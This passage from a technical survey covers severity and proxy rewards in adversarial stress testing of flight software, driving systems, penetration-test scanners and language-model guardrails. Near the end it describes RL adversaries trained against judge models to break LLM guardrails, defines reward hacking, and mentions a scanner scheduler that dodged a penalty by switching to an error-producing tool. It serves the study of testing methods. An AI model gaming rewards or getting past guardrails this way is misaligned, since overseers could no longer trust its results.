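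Conditional value at risk depends on what lies beyond that point, which a sample of this size may not contain. In the three-failure example, 2,995 random runs have only a 3% chance of including C. Without C, the estimated conditional value at risk would be at most 5, while the true value is 6.95. *Achieving Efficiency in Black Box Simulation of Distribution Tails* (2021) describes this as a general difficulty in estimating tail risks and lists importance sampling among the main remedies. An adversary can help supply the rare, severe failures that importance sampling needs.

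*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used these measures to compare driving policies, with closing speed at impact as the cost. It calculated the mean, value at risk, conditional value at risk and worst case over the failures that adaptive stress testing had found, without weighting them by their frequency in ordinary use. For example, if an adversary found A, B and C equally often, their average cost would be about 69 without that weighting and about 1.5 with it. The measures therefore describe the failures the adversary found, not the tail of costs in ordinary use that an insurer would pay for.

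A tail measure such as conditional value at risk is also difficult to use directly as a reward. It is defined over a distribution of runs, so the simulator cannot return it at the end of a single run. The adversary has to produce a set of runs that covers the tail in the right proportions, which is closer to estimating a failure rate than to finding the worst failure.

### A severity reward for flight-management software

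*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) includes severity in the reward. The research team, which included engineers from GE Aviation, tested the trajectory predictor of a commercial flight management system that was still in development. A flight management system guides an aircraft between airports along a series of positions called waypoints. The trajectory predictor takes the airports, waypoints and winds and calculates a detailed path of straight segments and turning arcs, which other software uses to direct the autopilot.

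The researchers looked for an internal inconsistency. The predictor gives a length for each arc, and anyone can calculate the same length from the arc's angle and radius. A run counted as a failure if the two lengths differed by more than 10 feet.

The adversary composed flight plans from San Francisco to Los Angeles. It placed 12 waypoints and set the wind at each by choosing random seeds. The probabilities came from a model of ordinary plans, in which waypoints were 50 nautical miles apart on average, with a wide spread chosen by an expert, and the wind distribution was based on weather data. The predictor needs a complete plan and takes a lot of computation to run, so the simulator called it once per plan and gave the entire reward at the end.

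The miss distance used the largest arc discrepancy in the plan:

d = 100 × log(10 ft / discrepancy)

This is positive for discrepancies below 10 feet, zero at 10 feet and negative above. The scale of 100 kept log p from dominating d. The reward was then

- 100 × (log p − d) if the plan caused a failure
- log p − d if it did not

Subtracting d gives the adversary a higher reward for a larger error. The factor of 100 in the first line was meant as a bonus for finding a failure, but it multiplies a number that may be negative. The following scores are for a plan with a log-probability of −300.

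| Largest discrepancy | Failure? | log p − d | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ft | No | −311 | −311 |
| 100 ft | Yes | −70 | −6,974 |
| 200 ft | Yes | −0.4 | −43 |
| 1,000 ft | Yes | 161 | 16,052 |

The 100-foot error is a failure at ten times the limit, yet it scores far worse than a near miss of 9 feet. At this log-probability, a failure outranks the near miss only when the error reaches about 195 feet, and its reward becomes positive only at about 201 feet. The standard reward of Koren and colleagues avoids this by ranking failures above safe runs. Adding a large enough constant for failure, instead of multiplying by 100, would have kept that order and still given larger errors higher rewards.

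The point at which failures become worthwhile also depends on the units. If the spreads listed in the study are standard deviations, a typical 12-waypoint plan has a log-probability of about −240, and the reward turns positive at about 110 feet. Measuring angles in radians instead of degrees would raise the log-probability to about −140 and lower that point to about 40 feet, even though the aircraft would fly the same route. Moss and colleagues do warn that their reward may not suit other problems.

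Multiplying every failure's score by 100 doesn't change how the failures rank against each other, so severity affects their ranking only through d. Since −d equals 100 × log(discrepancy / 10 ft), the quantity log p − d is the logarithm of p × (discrepancy / 10 ft)^100, which is the product rule with the cost raised to the hundredth power. A failure with twice the error therefore outranks one that is 10³⁰ times as probable. Once the adversary has found failures, this reward is very close to rewarding severity alone.

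### What the search found

Moss and colleagues compared tree search under this reward with three alternatives, giving each 5,000 runs. The first sampled randomly from the model of ordinary plans. The second was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution towards the runs that came closest to failure. Its initial distribution placed waypoints only about 1 nautical mile apart. The third drew routes from a navigational database, the developers' usual source of test cases. The table's final column converts the lowest value of d back into a distance.

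| Method | Failures | First failure at run | Lowest d | Largest discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route database | 0 | none | 411 | 0.16 ft |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 | −1,128 | 130 nautical miles |
| Cross-entropy | 24 | 249 | −1,077 | 79 nautical miles |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 | −1,148 | 159 nautical miles |

Adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures, nearly 900 times as many as random sampling. Many of them, however, came from plans with the same waypoint twice in a row, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some cases differed only slightly. Halfway through the random completion of each plan, their search inserted the best choice found so far, which helped it find failures sooner but also led it back to the same ones.

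Only adaptive stress testing found some failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical, and these may have been the most useful discovery. In one, the waypoints were 486 feet apart, and the predicted arc ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. A developer who had seen only exact duplicates might have added a check to reject repeated waypoints, and this plan would have passed it.

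Moss and colleagues conclude that their method found more failures, and that these were more severe and more likely. The evidence on severity is weak. Adaptive stress testing found 4,394 errors and random sampling found five. The largest of 4,394 errors would ordinarily exceed the largest of five even if the reward ignored severity, and here it was only about 22% larger. The researchers also did not run the same tree search with the standard reward, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the severity term from the effect of searching harder.

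It is also unclear how much harm the flaw in the reward did. If the plans that passed scored about as well as those from random sampling, the typical failure in the adaptive search had an error of around 105 nautical miles, and errors between 10 and 200 feet, which the reward penalizes, must have been a small minority. The predictor may seldom make errors of that size, or the reward may have steered the search away from them. Running the search again with an additive bonus would show which explanation is right.

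The study's printed formula for relative likelihood does not match its interpretation of the results. The formula divides the average log-probability of a method's failures by that of random sampling's failures, and the stated interpretation is that values above one mean a higher likelihood. Because both logarithms are negative here, a ratio above one would mean a lower likelihood. The reported values are 13.1 for adaptive stress testing and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ for the cross-entropy method. Under the printed formula, the second value would mean that the cross-entropy failures were almost certain to occur. The values make sense as ordinary probability ratios, which also fits the paper's description of the adaptive stress testing failures as about ten times as likely as those from random sampling.

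Even on that reading, a ratio of 13.1 is a difference of 2.6 in log p. Plans drawn at random from the study's model vary in log p with a standard deviation of about 5. If failing plans vary as much, the average of five of them is uncertain by about 2.2, so the apparent advantage could easily be due to chance. In any case, doubling the error can make up for a 10³⁰-fold drop in probability under this reward, so there is little reason to expect it to produce likely failures.

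A large arc discrepancy does not necessarily lead to a serious accident. Moss and colleagues say that judging the effect on a flight would require running each failing plan through the complete flight management system, with simulated aircraft motion, guidance and control. They had not done this, so their severity term measured the size of a calculation error, not its consequences. An arc 159 nautical miles too long might be so absurd that other software or a pilot would reject it, whereas an error of 300 feet might pass unnoticed and alter the aircraft's path.

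## Proxy measures of danger and how they mislead

A search agent needs a score after every run, including the many runs in which nothing goes wrong, but simulators can rarely calculate the harm a failure would do. Testers therefore base the reward on a proxy measure, an easily computed quantity that stands in for danger or severity, such as the arc discrepancy in the flight-management tests. Some proxies measure how close a run came to failing, others measure how bad a failure was, and few measure both.

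### The main proxies

Miss distance, in its simplest form, is the smallest gap during a run between the system under test and whatever it should avoid. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2021), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, give a predictive version that a tester can calculate at any moment. Let p₁(t + s) and p₂(t + s) be the positions that a motion model predicts for two road users s seconds after time t. Then

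distance of closest encounter = the minimum, over all s ≥ 0, of the distance between p₁(t + s) and p₂(t + s)

Time to collision uses the same predictions:

time to collision = the smallest s ≥ 0 at which that distance is zero, or infinity if it never reaches zero

When one vehicle follows another and both hold their speed, time to collision is the gap between them divided by the rate at which it shrinks. A car 20 metres behind another and 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of four seconds.

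A robustness value measures how far a run was from breaking a formal rule. Testers write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. For the rule "the gap always exceeds 2 metres", the robustness value is the minimum of (gap − 2) during the run. The value is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size is the margin. If a rule joins two requirements with "and", the robustness value is the smaller of their two values.

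The choice of units can also change what the adversary targets. Suppose a rule requires the gap to stay above 2 metres and the speed below 15 metres per second. A run with a smallest gap of 5 metres and a top speed of 14 metres per second has margins of 3 and 1. The speed margin is smaller, so the adversary gains by making the car go faster. If the tester measures speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 3.6. The gap margin is now smaller, so the adversary tries to reduce the gap instead.

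When the system under test is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, its developers used a reward to teach it a task. Some testers treat a low total of that reward as a sign of danger.

| Proxy | Does it measure nearness to failure? | Does it measure severity? |
|---|---|---|
| Miss distance | Yes, in metres | No, it is zero in every collision |
| Time to collision | Yes, in seconds, if the motion model is right | No, it is also zero in every collision |
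| Closing speed | No | Partly, at the moment of impact |
| Robustness value | Yes, nearness to breaking the rule | Only if the rule limits a harmful quantity |
| Tested agent's own reward | Only if it falls as failure approaches | Only if it is lower for worse failures |

Closing speed is only a partial measure of severity, because an impact that dents a van can kill a cyclist at the same speed. Before an impact, it is a poor indicator of danger, since two cars in opposite lanes can approach each other at 50 metres per second and pass safely.

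### Equal times to collision, unequal crashes

Suppose two cars of the same mass approach stationary obstacles. Both have a time to collision of two seconds, and both drivers take one second to start braking.

| | Slow car | Fast car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle | 4 m | 40 m |
| Speed | 2 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Time to collision | 2 s | 2 s |
| Impact speed without braking | 2 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Deceleration needed after the one-second delay | 1 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
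| Outcome if the car brakes at 8 m/s² | Stops in time | Hits at 8.9 m/s |

If neither car brakes, the fast car hits with 100 times the kinetic energy of the slow one. If both brake, the slow car can stop gently, but the fast car still crashes at about 32 kilometres per hour. A reward based on time to collision would be the same for both cars.

A fixed threshold can even rank the less dangerous of two situations as the more dangerous. *AgentDrive*, a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios (2026), classes times to collision below 0.5 seconds as unsafe and those between 0.5 and 1 second as near misses. A car moving at 1 metre per second towards a parked car 40 centimetres away would count as unsafe. A car moving at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 33 metres away would count as safe, because its time to collision is 1.1 seconds. Yet it would have to decelerate at nearly 14 metres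 per second squared to stop in time.

Time to collision can also miss danger. If one car follows another 2 metres behind on a motorway at the same speed, the gap is not shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a measure that also uses the following car's acceleration, to catch dangerous states that look safe by time to collision. Westhofen and colleagues explain that at intersections, a model that treats vehicles as points rarely predicts that two of them will occupy exactly the same place at the same time, so the time to collision is often infinite.

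The tester must also turn a value that changes from moment to moment into one score for the run. Suppose one run has a time to collision of 0.5 seconds for 0.2 seconds, and another has 1.4 seconds for ten seconds. The first run looks more dangerous when scored by minimum time to collision, but the second does when scored by total time below 1.5 seconds. Westhofen and colleagues say that nobody can yet name a best method for all purposes.

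Some measures combine nearness with severity. For vehicles whose paths cross, one conflict index in their review is

α × ΔK × e^(−β × PET)

PET is the post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the other entering it. ΔK is the change in kinetic energy that a collision would have caused, α is the proportion of that energy that would reach the passengers, and β controls how quickly the estimated collision probability falls as the interval grows. The score resembles the product of probability and severity, but the choice of β can change which conflict ranks as more dangerous. With α at 1 and β at 1 per second, a 900-kilojoule conflict with a three-second interval scores about 45, and a 100-kilojoule conflict with a one-second interval scores about 37. Raising β to 1.5 per second reverses their order, with scores of about 10 and 22.

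### What an early crash shows

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses "time-to-collision" for a different quantity. In its method, one language model writes scenarios for two vehicles near the car under test, and a more capable one gives it new directions when the search stops improving. The paper reports a mean time-to-collision of 18.3 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds for PAFOT, a genetic algorithm, and 30.3 seconds for ChatScene, which turns text descriptions into scenarios.

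These figures are the time from the start of the simulation to the crash, in runs of at most 60 seconds. A lower figure means that the crash came earlier, but not that the car had less warning or hit harder. The study did not measure impact severity.

Starting positions alone can change the result. Ghazal and colleagues observe that their scenarios often bring vehicles close to the car within the first few steps, while ChatScene's often need a long approach. They suspect that PAFOT sometimes placed a vehicle right beside the car, causing bursts of almost instant collisions. An adversary rewarded for early crashes could learn to place vehicles the same way.

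Their results also show that the time to a crash is a poor guide to whether the car could have avoided it. When they reduced the car's target speed by 20%, the mean time to a crash rose only from 17.4 to 19.2 seconds, but the proportion of crashes they classed as avoidable rose from 40% to 80%. They classed a crash as avoidable if the car had room to stop or swerve in the last two seconds.

### Conditions for a useful proxy

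Let m(x) be the value of a proxy for a run x, with higher values for greater danger. To guide a search towards severe failures, m should meet three conditions:

- It varies among safe runs. Otherwise the adversary cannot tell a near miss from an uneventful run.
- It improves towards the failure set. Small changes that each raise m should eventually produce a failure, and the search should not get stuck at a high-scoring safe run.
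- It ranks failures by severity. If failure a is worse than failure b, then m(a) should be greater than m(b).

Miss distance usually varies among safe runs and often shrinks as runs get closer to failure, but it cannot rank collisions. Impact speed can, but it is undefined for runs without a collision. A tester can score safe runs by miss distance and collisions by impact speed, adding a bonus to collisions large enough that every collision scores higher than every near miss.

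Benchmarks for driving programs have similar gaps. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) describes nuPlan, whose score combines progress, comfort and the minimum time to collision but drops to zero after any at-fault collision. The score can rank runs without such a collision, but it is the same for a scrape and a fatal crash. A count of collisions cannot rank runs that have none. In a Waymo simulation challenge, a policy that never moved reduced the collision rate to zero but was not safe.

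The correct order is enough for an adversary that maximises severity alone, but one that maximises probability times cost also needs the right proportions.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. It happens when optimisation finds cases where the two differ. Suppose a proxy for danger scores 10,000 possible runs. Ten are crashes that score 9, one is a harmless run that scores 10, and the rest score below 5. A tester who checked a random sample would probably conclude that the proxy was excellent, but an adversary that maximised the score perfectly would return the harmless run every time. This can happen without any intention to cheat, and a better optimiser is more likely to find such runs.

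### Searches guided by the tested agent's reward

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) compared searches on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a humanoid walk. They trained the agents until failures were rare, between 56 and 226 in 100,000 random tests. Each test specified only the starting conditions, such as the pole's angle and speed.

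The paper's own method, Prior Random Testing, ignores the agent's reward. It places each new test in a wide gap between earlier tests and favours the conditions the tester expects to be hardest. Three of the rival methods, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD, use the reward to choose tests. A fourth, G-Model, generates tests with a trained model and does not use the reward. The table gives the average number of tests needed to find the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

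| Method | Pole | Spacecraft | Hill car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

In the pole task, every safe run earned the same reward, exactly 500. The three reward-guided methods needed three to five times as many tests as random testing. A constant reward alone should not make a search worse than random, so something else in these methods probably caused the extra tests. Lin and colleagues point out that many of these methods concentrate on small regions, while random testing spreads its tests out.

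The spacecraft's reward varied, but it was misleading. Safe landings from the middle of the test range earned low rewards, while the failures lay towards one corner. All three reward-guided methods needed slightly more tests than random testing. For the humanoid, high-reward runs surrounded some of the failures, and the reward-guided methods had mixed results.

The reward helped most with the hill car, because low-reward successes surrounded the failures. MDPFuzz found a failure after 96 tests on average, compared with 444 for Prior Random Testing. However, MDPFuzz first needed 2,000 passing runs as starting material, which the count appears to leave out. At the hill car's failure rate, 2,000 random runs would have a 67% chance of finding a failure before the search began.

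Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing, but it both spread its tests out and used the tester's knowledge of what makes each task hard, so this result does not show how much spreading helps by itself. For the pole, the spacecraft and the humanoid, using that knowledge meant starting with the most extreme conditions allowed. Random testing is better evidence for spreading tests out, because it used no such knowledge and still beat every reward-guided method on the pole and the spacecraft. On the humanoid, the advantage of Prior Random Testing over CureFuzz and QD was not statistically significant.

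### Getting closer without colliding

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of MORLOT, a method Haq and colleagues presented in 2023. MORLOT's adversary controls the weather, a pedestrian and a vehicle ahead of the car under test. It tries to make a neural-network driving program violate six requirements, such as keeping to its lane and avoiding the vehicle ahead. For most requirements, the reward is 1 divided by the distance to a violation, and jumps to 1,000,000 when a violation occurs.

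Haq and colleagues found that MORLOT beat random testing, but their comparison was unfair. MORLOT counted every collision that the simulator's sensors detected. The random baseline ran with those sensors off and counted a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. In most sensor-detected collisions, the calculated distance came close to zero but did not reach it. Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on three routes, for four hours each time. The table gives the average number of violations per run.

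| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the sensors on, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. The original advantage came from using the calculated distance as a proxy to decide whether random testing had caused a collision.

The parts of MORLOT's reward also interfered with each other. At each step, MORLOT pursued whichever unmet objective had earned the highest reward at the previous step. Objects such as traffic signs gave high rewards because the car often passed near them, though it never hit one in these tests. So after causing the easier violations, MORLOT spent much of its remaining time on signs. The reward for keeping the car from its destination fell as the car drove, almost regardless of what the adversary did,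 and the reward for traffic violations was zero until one happened. Separately, the learning algorithm treated almost every combination of positions and speeds as a new state, so it could rarely reuse what it had learned.

Giamattei and colleagues then simplified the objective to collisions with the vehicle ahead and used a neural network that could generalise between similar states. This adversary caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left turn. There it steadily reduced the distance between the vehicles without causing more collisions.

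On the other two routes, the same steering drove the adversary's vehicle into roadside obstacles. The vehicle stopped there with its tail in the car's lane, and the car hit it. On the left turn, steering closer seldom produced a collision. Random testing did better there because its vehicle mostly went straight and hit an obstacle at the start of the bend.

A larger collision bonus would probably not have solved this. The distance reward was at most about 100 per step, so one collision was already worth as much as 10,000 steps at that level. But the adversary received the distance reward at every step and seldom experienced a collision, so it learned mostly from the distance reward.

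Giamattei and colleagues suggest rewarding the estimated probability of a collision, as Lu and colleagues do in DeepCollision, another reinforcement-learning method for testing driving systems. The estimate uses speed as well as distance. Earlier, *DeepQTest* (2023) compared three reward functions and found that time to collision worked best overall. With that reward, it also produced more realistic collisions than DeepCollision, in less time. These results concern finding collisions, and time to collision cannot rank them by severity.

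### Evidence without a break-in

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses. On practice targets, the tester often proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) compares five ways for an automated scanner to choose its next tool and web address. Two follow fixed priorities, and three adapt to what happened earlier in the scan.

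In the first trial, the adaptive schedulers collected six times as much graded evidence as the fixed ones on a target where tools often failed, but they used between 40% and more than half of their steps on a tool that failed every time. Three larger campaigns followed, each with 75 runs (five targets, three random seeds and five schedulers). No scheduler captured a flag in any of them.

In the last campaign, Moutesidis removed the two known sources of repeated tool failures. The adaptive schedulers then tied with one another on evidence in every matched run, and the fixed schedulers closed much of the gap, matching the adaptive ones on two of the five targets. The sixfold gain had come largely from avoiding broken tools, which is useful for a scanner but is not evidence about the target's security.

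Errors in measuring the reward made the results harder to interpret. Some tools recorded an empty web address, so the scanner treated each repetition as new and rewarded it. Two schedulers each kept rerunning a failing tool, but one scored +44.4 and the other −8.1 because only the first scheduler's tool recorded an empty address. After Moutesidis corrected this, the scheduler that learned most directly from reward avoided the penalty for skipped actions by switching to a tool that produced errors. Rescoring the runs without that penalty reversed the order in every comparison between adaptive schedulers.

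Other errors came from the scanner itself. Its rate limiter, which slows requests to protect the target, returned messages that looked like failures of the target. A missing software component caused one tool to produce about 777 errors without ever reaching a target. Even a well-chosen proxy fails if the system recording it makes mistakes like these.

Moutesidis then tested a scheduler that lowers the priority of actions that keep producing nothing new, without learning from reward. It repeated itself less than a fixed scheduler on six of eight further targets and tied on the other two. The largest reduction was from 51 repeated choices to 18, out of 60 steps. Fewer repetitions are also only a proxy for finding vulnerabilities, and Moutesidis does not claim that the scheduler found more.

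### Checking proxies against real crashes

A proxy that works in a simulator may still be a poor measure of danger on real roads. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports that very low times to collision indicate danger, but that researchers disagree on where danger begins. Values between 1 and 2.5 seconds are ambiguous, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The correlation between the number of near misses and the number of crashes also varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design. The paper concludes that such measures can rank encounters by severity but cannot reliably quantify absolute risk. If severity means the harm in a crash, time to collision cannot reliably rank it either, because a slow car and a fast car can have the same time to collision but would cause different amounts of harm.

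Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, learn a danger score partly from recorded crashes and near-crashes. Recordings do not come with a correct danger score for each moment, so the method learns from pairs. A moment just before a crash should score higher than an earlier moment in the same sequence, and a dangerous encounter should score higher than an ordinary one. Simple physical changes to a situation supply further pairs. If R is the score, the model's probability that situation a is more dangerous than situation b is

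1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

A difference of 2 therefore corresponds to a probability of about 88%. On two large datasets of recorded driving, 100-Car and SHRP2, the learned score gave earlier and more precise collision warnings than the proxies Li and colleagues compared it with.

This score ranks situations by how likely they are to end in a collision, so a tester would still need a separate measure of severity. The evidence for it also comes only from recorded traffic, where nobody was trying to raise the score. An adversary that maximised it would look for unusual situations in which the score overstates the danger.

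## Severity scores assigned by tables, rules and judge models

Many failures can't be scored by a physical measurement such as impact speed. When an intruder copies a payroll database or a chatbot reveals a customer's phone number, the severity score has to come from someone's judgement, usually through a table, a written rule or a language model that grades the result.

### Ranks and quantities

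An ordinal scale only ranks failures by severity. If a tester grades minor, serious and critical failures as 1, 2 and 3, any other increasing numbers, such as 1, 3 and 10, would express the same judgement. Multiplying the probability of a failure by the loss it causes requires a ratio scale, such as money lost, on which a score twice as high means a loss twice as large.

Suppose failure X is serious and has a probability of 2%, while failure Y is critical and has a probability of 1%.

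| Labels | X: probability × severity | Y: probability × severity | Preferred failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 | 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 | X |
| 1, 3, 10 | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | Y |

Nobody has changed their mind about either failure, but the adversary now looks for a different one.

Reinforcement learning maximises an average, which causes similar trouble. Suppose one disturbance always produces a serious failure, and another produces a critical failure 40% of the time and a minor one otherwise. Their average severities are 2 and 1.8 with the first set of labels but 3 and 4.6 with the second set, so the adversary switches from the first disturbance to the other. Even an adversary that ignores likelihood therefore needs meaningful gaps between the grades, unless each of its choices always has the same outcome.

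Repeating the search with different severity thresholds avoids both problems, because a threshold uses only the order of the grades.

### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Network testers often take severity from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard that scores software security flaws from 0 to 10. Scores of 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or more critical. The main score, called the base score, combines exploitability (how easy the attack is) with impact (how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses).

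In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) explain that the system's maintainers built version 3 by sorting a sample of real flaws into five ranked levels of severity. The maintainers then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each flaw in a suitable range of scores. The resulting equation includes a term raised to the 15th power, and the maintainers gave no reason in the specification for its form or constants.

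To check the equation, Mell and colleagues asked 12 of the maintainers to compare 66 types of flaw, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. The official scores differed from the closest set of scores consistent with the maintainers' answers by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This is good evidence for the order of the scores but weak evidence for their ratios, such as whether an 8 is twice as bad as a 4, because the maintainers said only whether one flaw was equal to, worse than or much worse than another.

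CVSS version 4 also depends on expert rankings. Its designers grouped about 15 million combinations of inputs into 270 sets and used expert comparisons to order them, according to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains the system. The security centre CERT/CC leaves out the numerical scores because people often misused them. Its *CVSS v4 Assessment With SSVC* uses decision tables to assign the same ratings, from low to critical, directly. A search agent could use such ratings as thresholds.

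A base score also leaves out how likely an attack is in practice and what the vulnerable machine is used for. FIRST and the National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* both describe it as a measure of severity rather than risk. When a vendor publishes no details of a flaw, the database's staff assume the worst and score it 10. An agent that seeks high base scores would therefore favour some of the least documented flaws.

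### Rewards on attack graphs

An attack graph is a map of the moves open to an intruder. Its points are machines, accounts or means of access, and its links are the moves between them. A search agent needs a success probability and a reward for each move, and CVSS can supply both automatically. Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues (2021), in *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing*, start from this scheme and take its probabilities from earlier work by Hu and colleagues. Cody, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Exfiltration Paths Using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs*, use the following version:

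- A move succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3 if the attack's complexity is low, medium or high.
- Reaching a host earns Base Score + Exploitability Score / 10.
- Every step costs 1.
- Reaching the target earns 100.

In the 2021 version, the agent lost a point only for moves into dead ends.

Comparing two flaws shows what the host reward favours. An intruder can exploit both over the network without a password. One is easy to exploit and causes a partial loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other is hard to exploit and causes a total loss of all three. The scores below come from the equations of CVSS version 2, which has the three levels of complexity that the scheme needs.

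| | Easy flaw, partial loss | Hard flaw, total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Exploitability score | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| Reward for the host | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average attempts needed | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Reward after a cost of 1 per attempt | 7.4 | 4.8 |

The hard flaw does far more damage, but the agent gets a smaller reward for it. Ease of attack raises the base score, raises the reward further through the exploitability term, and reduces the number of attempts that count against the agent. A tester who wanted the reward to measure severity could use only the impact part of the score, which is 6.4 for the easy flaw and 10.0 for the hard one, and let the success probabilities account for difficulty.

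Those probabilities are ranks turned into numbers, and neither paper checks them against the success rates of real attacks. They also fit newer data poorly, because version 3 has only low and high complexity, which leaves the middle value of 0.6 unused.

Another problem with adding up host scores along a route is that the agent can earn points by visiting hosts it does not need. Cody and colleagues discount later rewards by 1% per step. Near the target, each extra step therefore loses the agent 1 point directly and about another point by delaying the final 100-point reward. A host worth 8.5 points would outweigh the penalty for a detour of up to four steps, even if a real intruder had no reason to go there. Cody and colleagues warn that CVSS scores do not generalise to whole attack paths.

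### Terrain and asset value

Both groups of researchers argue that the agent should respond mainly to the network's terrain, a term from military planning that here covers firewalls, monitored services and the routes between machines. Gangupantulu and colleagues argue that an agent trained only on vulnerability scores settles on unrealistic attacks because it ignores the obstacles that intruders plan around.

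One experiment added firewalls to a simulated network of 122 hosts in two ways. The first subtracted points from the agent's reward, ranging from 0.4 for a firewall that blocked secure remote login to 1.6 for one that blocked file transfer. The second kept the reward the same but lowered the chance that a move would succeed, so a 0.9 chance fell to 0.0072 or 0.0018. The agent's route grew from 62 moves to 91 with the penalties and 85 with the lower probabilities. Both new routes avoided a firewall on the original route. However, without records of real intrusions for comparison, the experiment cannot show that the new routes are more realistic.

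Cody and colleagues studied an intruder who has already stolen data and must get it out unnoticed. The risk to this intruder is the chance of detection, which a CVSS score does not measure. They estimated that chance from the services on each host, assuming that an experienced attacker can guess where the defences are. The penalty for exploiting a host was 6 points if it had authentication services, 4 if it had data services, and 2 if it had only security or common services. The penalty for scanning a host was one point lower than for exploiting it. They multiplied all these penalties by 0.7, 1.0 or 1.3 to represent intruders with different attitudes to detection.

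The expert who designed Cody and colleagues' 26-host network deliberately included two misconfigurations without telling the other researchers. Cody and colleagues report that the agents passed through one of the misconfigured hosts more than any other host, and they treat this as a success for the method, but the margin was narrow. Of the nine routes they list, five had that host as an intermediate stop and four had another host in the same subnet.

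The routes' rewards suggest that chance or incomplete training affected the routes. Any fixed sequence of actions and outcomes scores less when the penalties rise, so the best achievable score should fall as the penalty multiplier increases. But the best reported scores rose, from 57.8 at 0.7 to 62 at 1.0 and 68.3 at 1.3. The run that scored 68.3 would have scored at least as much under the lighter penalties, but the agents trained with those penalties either didn't find it or had more exploits fail by chance. The differences among the three routes are therefore weak evidence about how the penalties affect the agents' avoidance of detection.

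In *Crown Jewels Analysis using Reinforcement Learning with Attack Graphs*, Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues (2021) account for asset value through their choice of targets. They start from an organisation's "crown jewels", the systems it depends on most, and train an agent to travel from each possible entry point to each point within two moves of a crown jewel. They then look for routes with few moves and high rewards. A print server, their motivating example, would rank low in a table of asset values because losing it would hardly hurt the business, but it may be one or two moves from a critical system and give an intruder a good place to attack from.

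Reinforcement learning can learn the print server's value without a table entry, because the reward for reaching the final target raises the estimated value of the moves that lead there. This is a good argument for assigning severity only to the asset the intruder finally reaches and giving no points for the hosts on the way. The fixed reward of 100 would then have to vary with the asset, since otherwise a payroll database and an empty test server would be worth the same. However, the agent would learn nothing until it first reached a valuable asset.

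### Judge models

When the system under test is a language model, the adversary is usually another language model. The adversary writes a message and the system under test replies. A judge model then scores how harmful or non-compliant the reply is, and that score becomes the adversary's reward.

Some rewards are pass or fail. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) gives the adversary a reward of 1 if a safety classifier labels its message unsafe. Training takes little compute because it never queries the system under test, but the reward therefore does not measure whether that system fails. Ziakas and colleagues measured success afterwards, using replies from the target models and separate tests that the adversary had not trained on.

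A graded score helps most when the adversary seldom succeeds. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) tests financial-services guardrails, which filter a language model's inputs and outputs. A judge scores each reply's compliance with the policy from 0 to 1, with lower scores for worse violations. The reward is r = 1 − c, where c is the compliance score, and a reply counts as a break if c is below 0.25.

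The adversary writes 12 attacks for each goal, and the training algorithm compares each attack with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.1)

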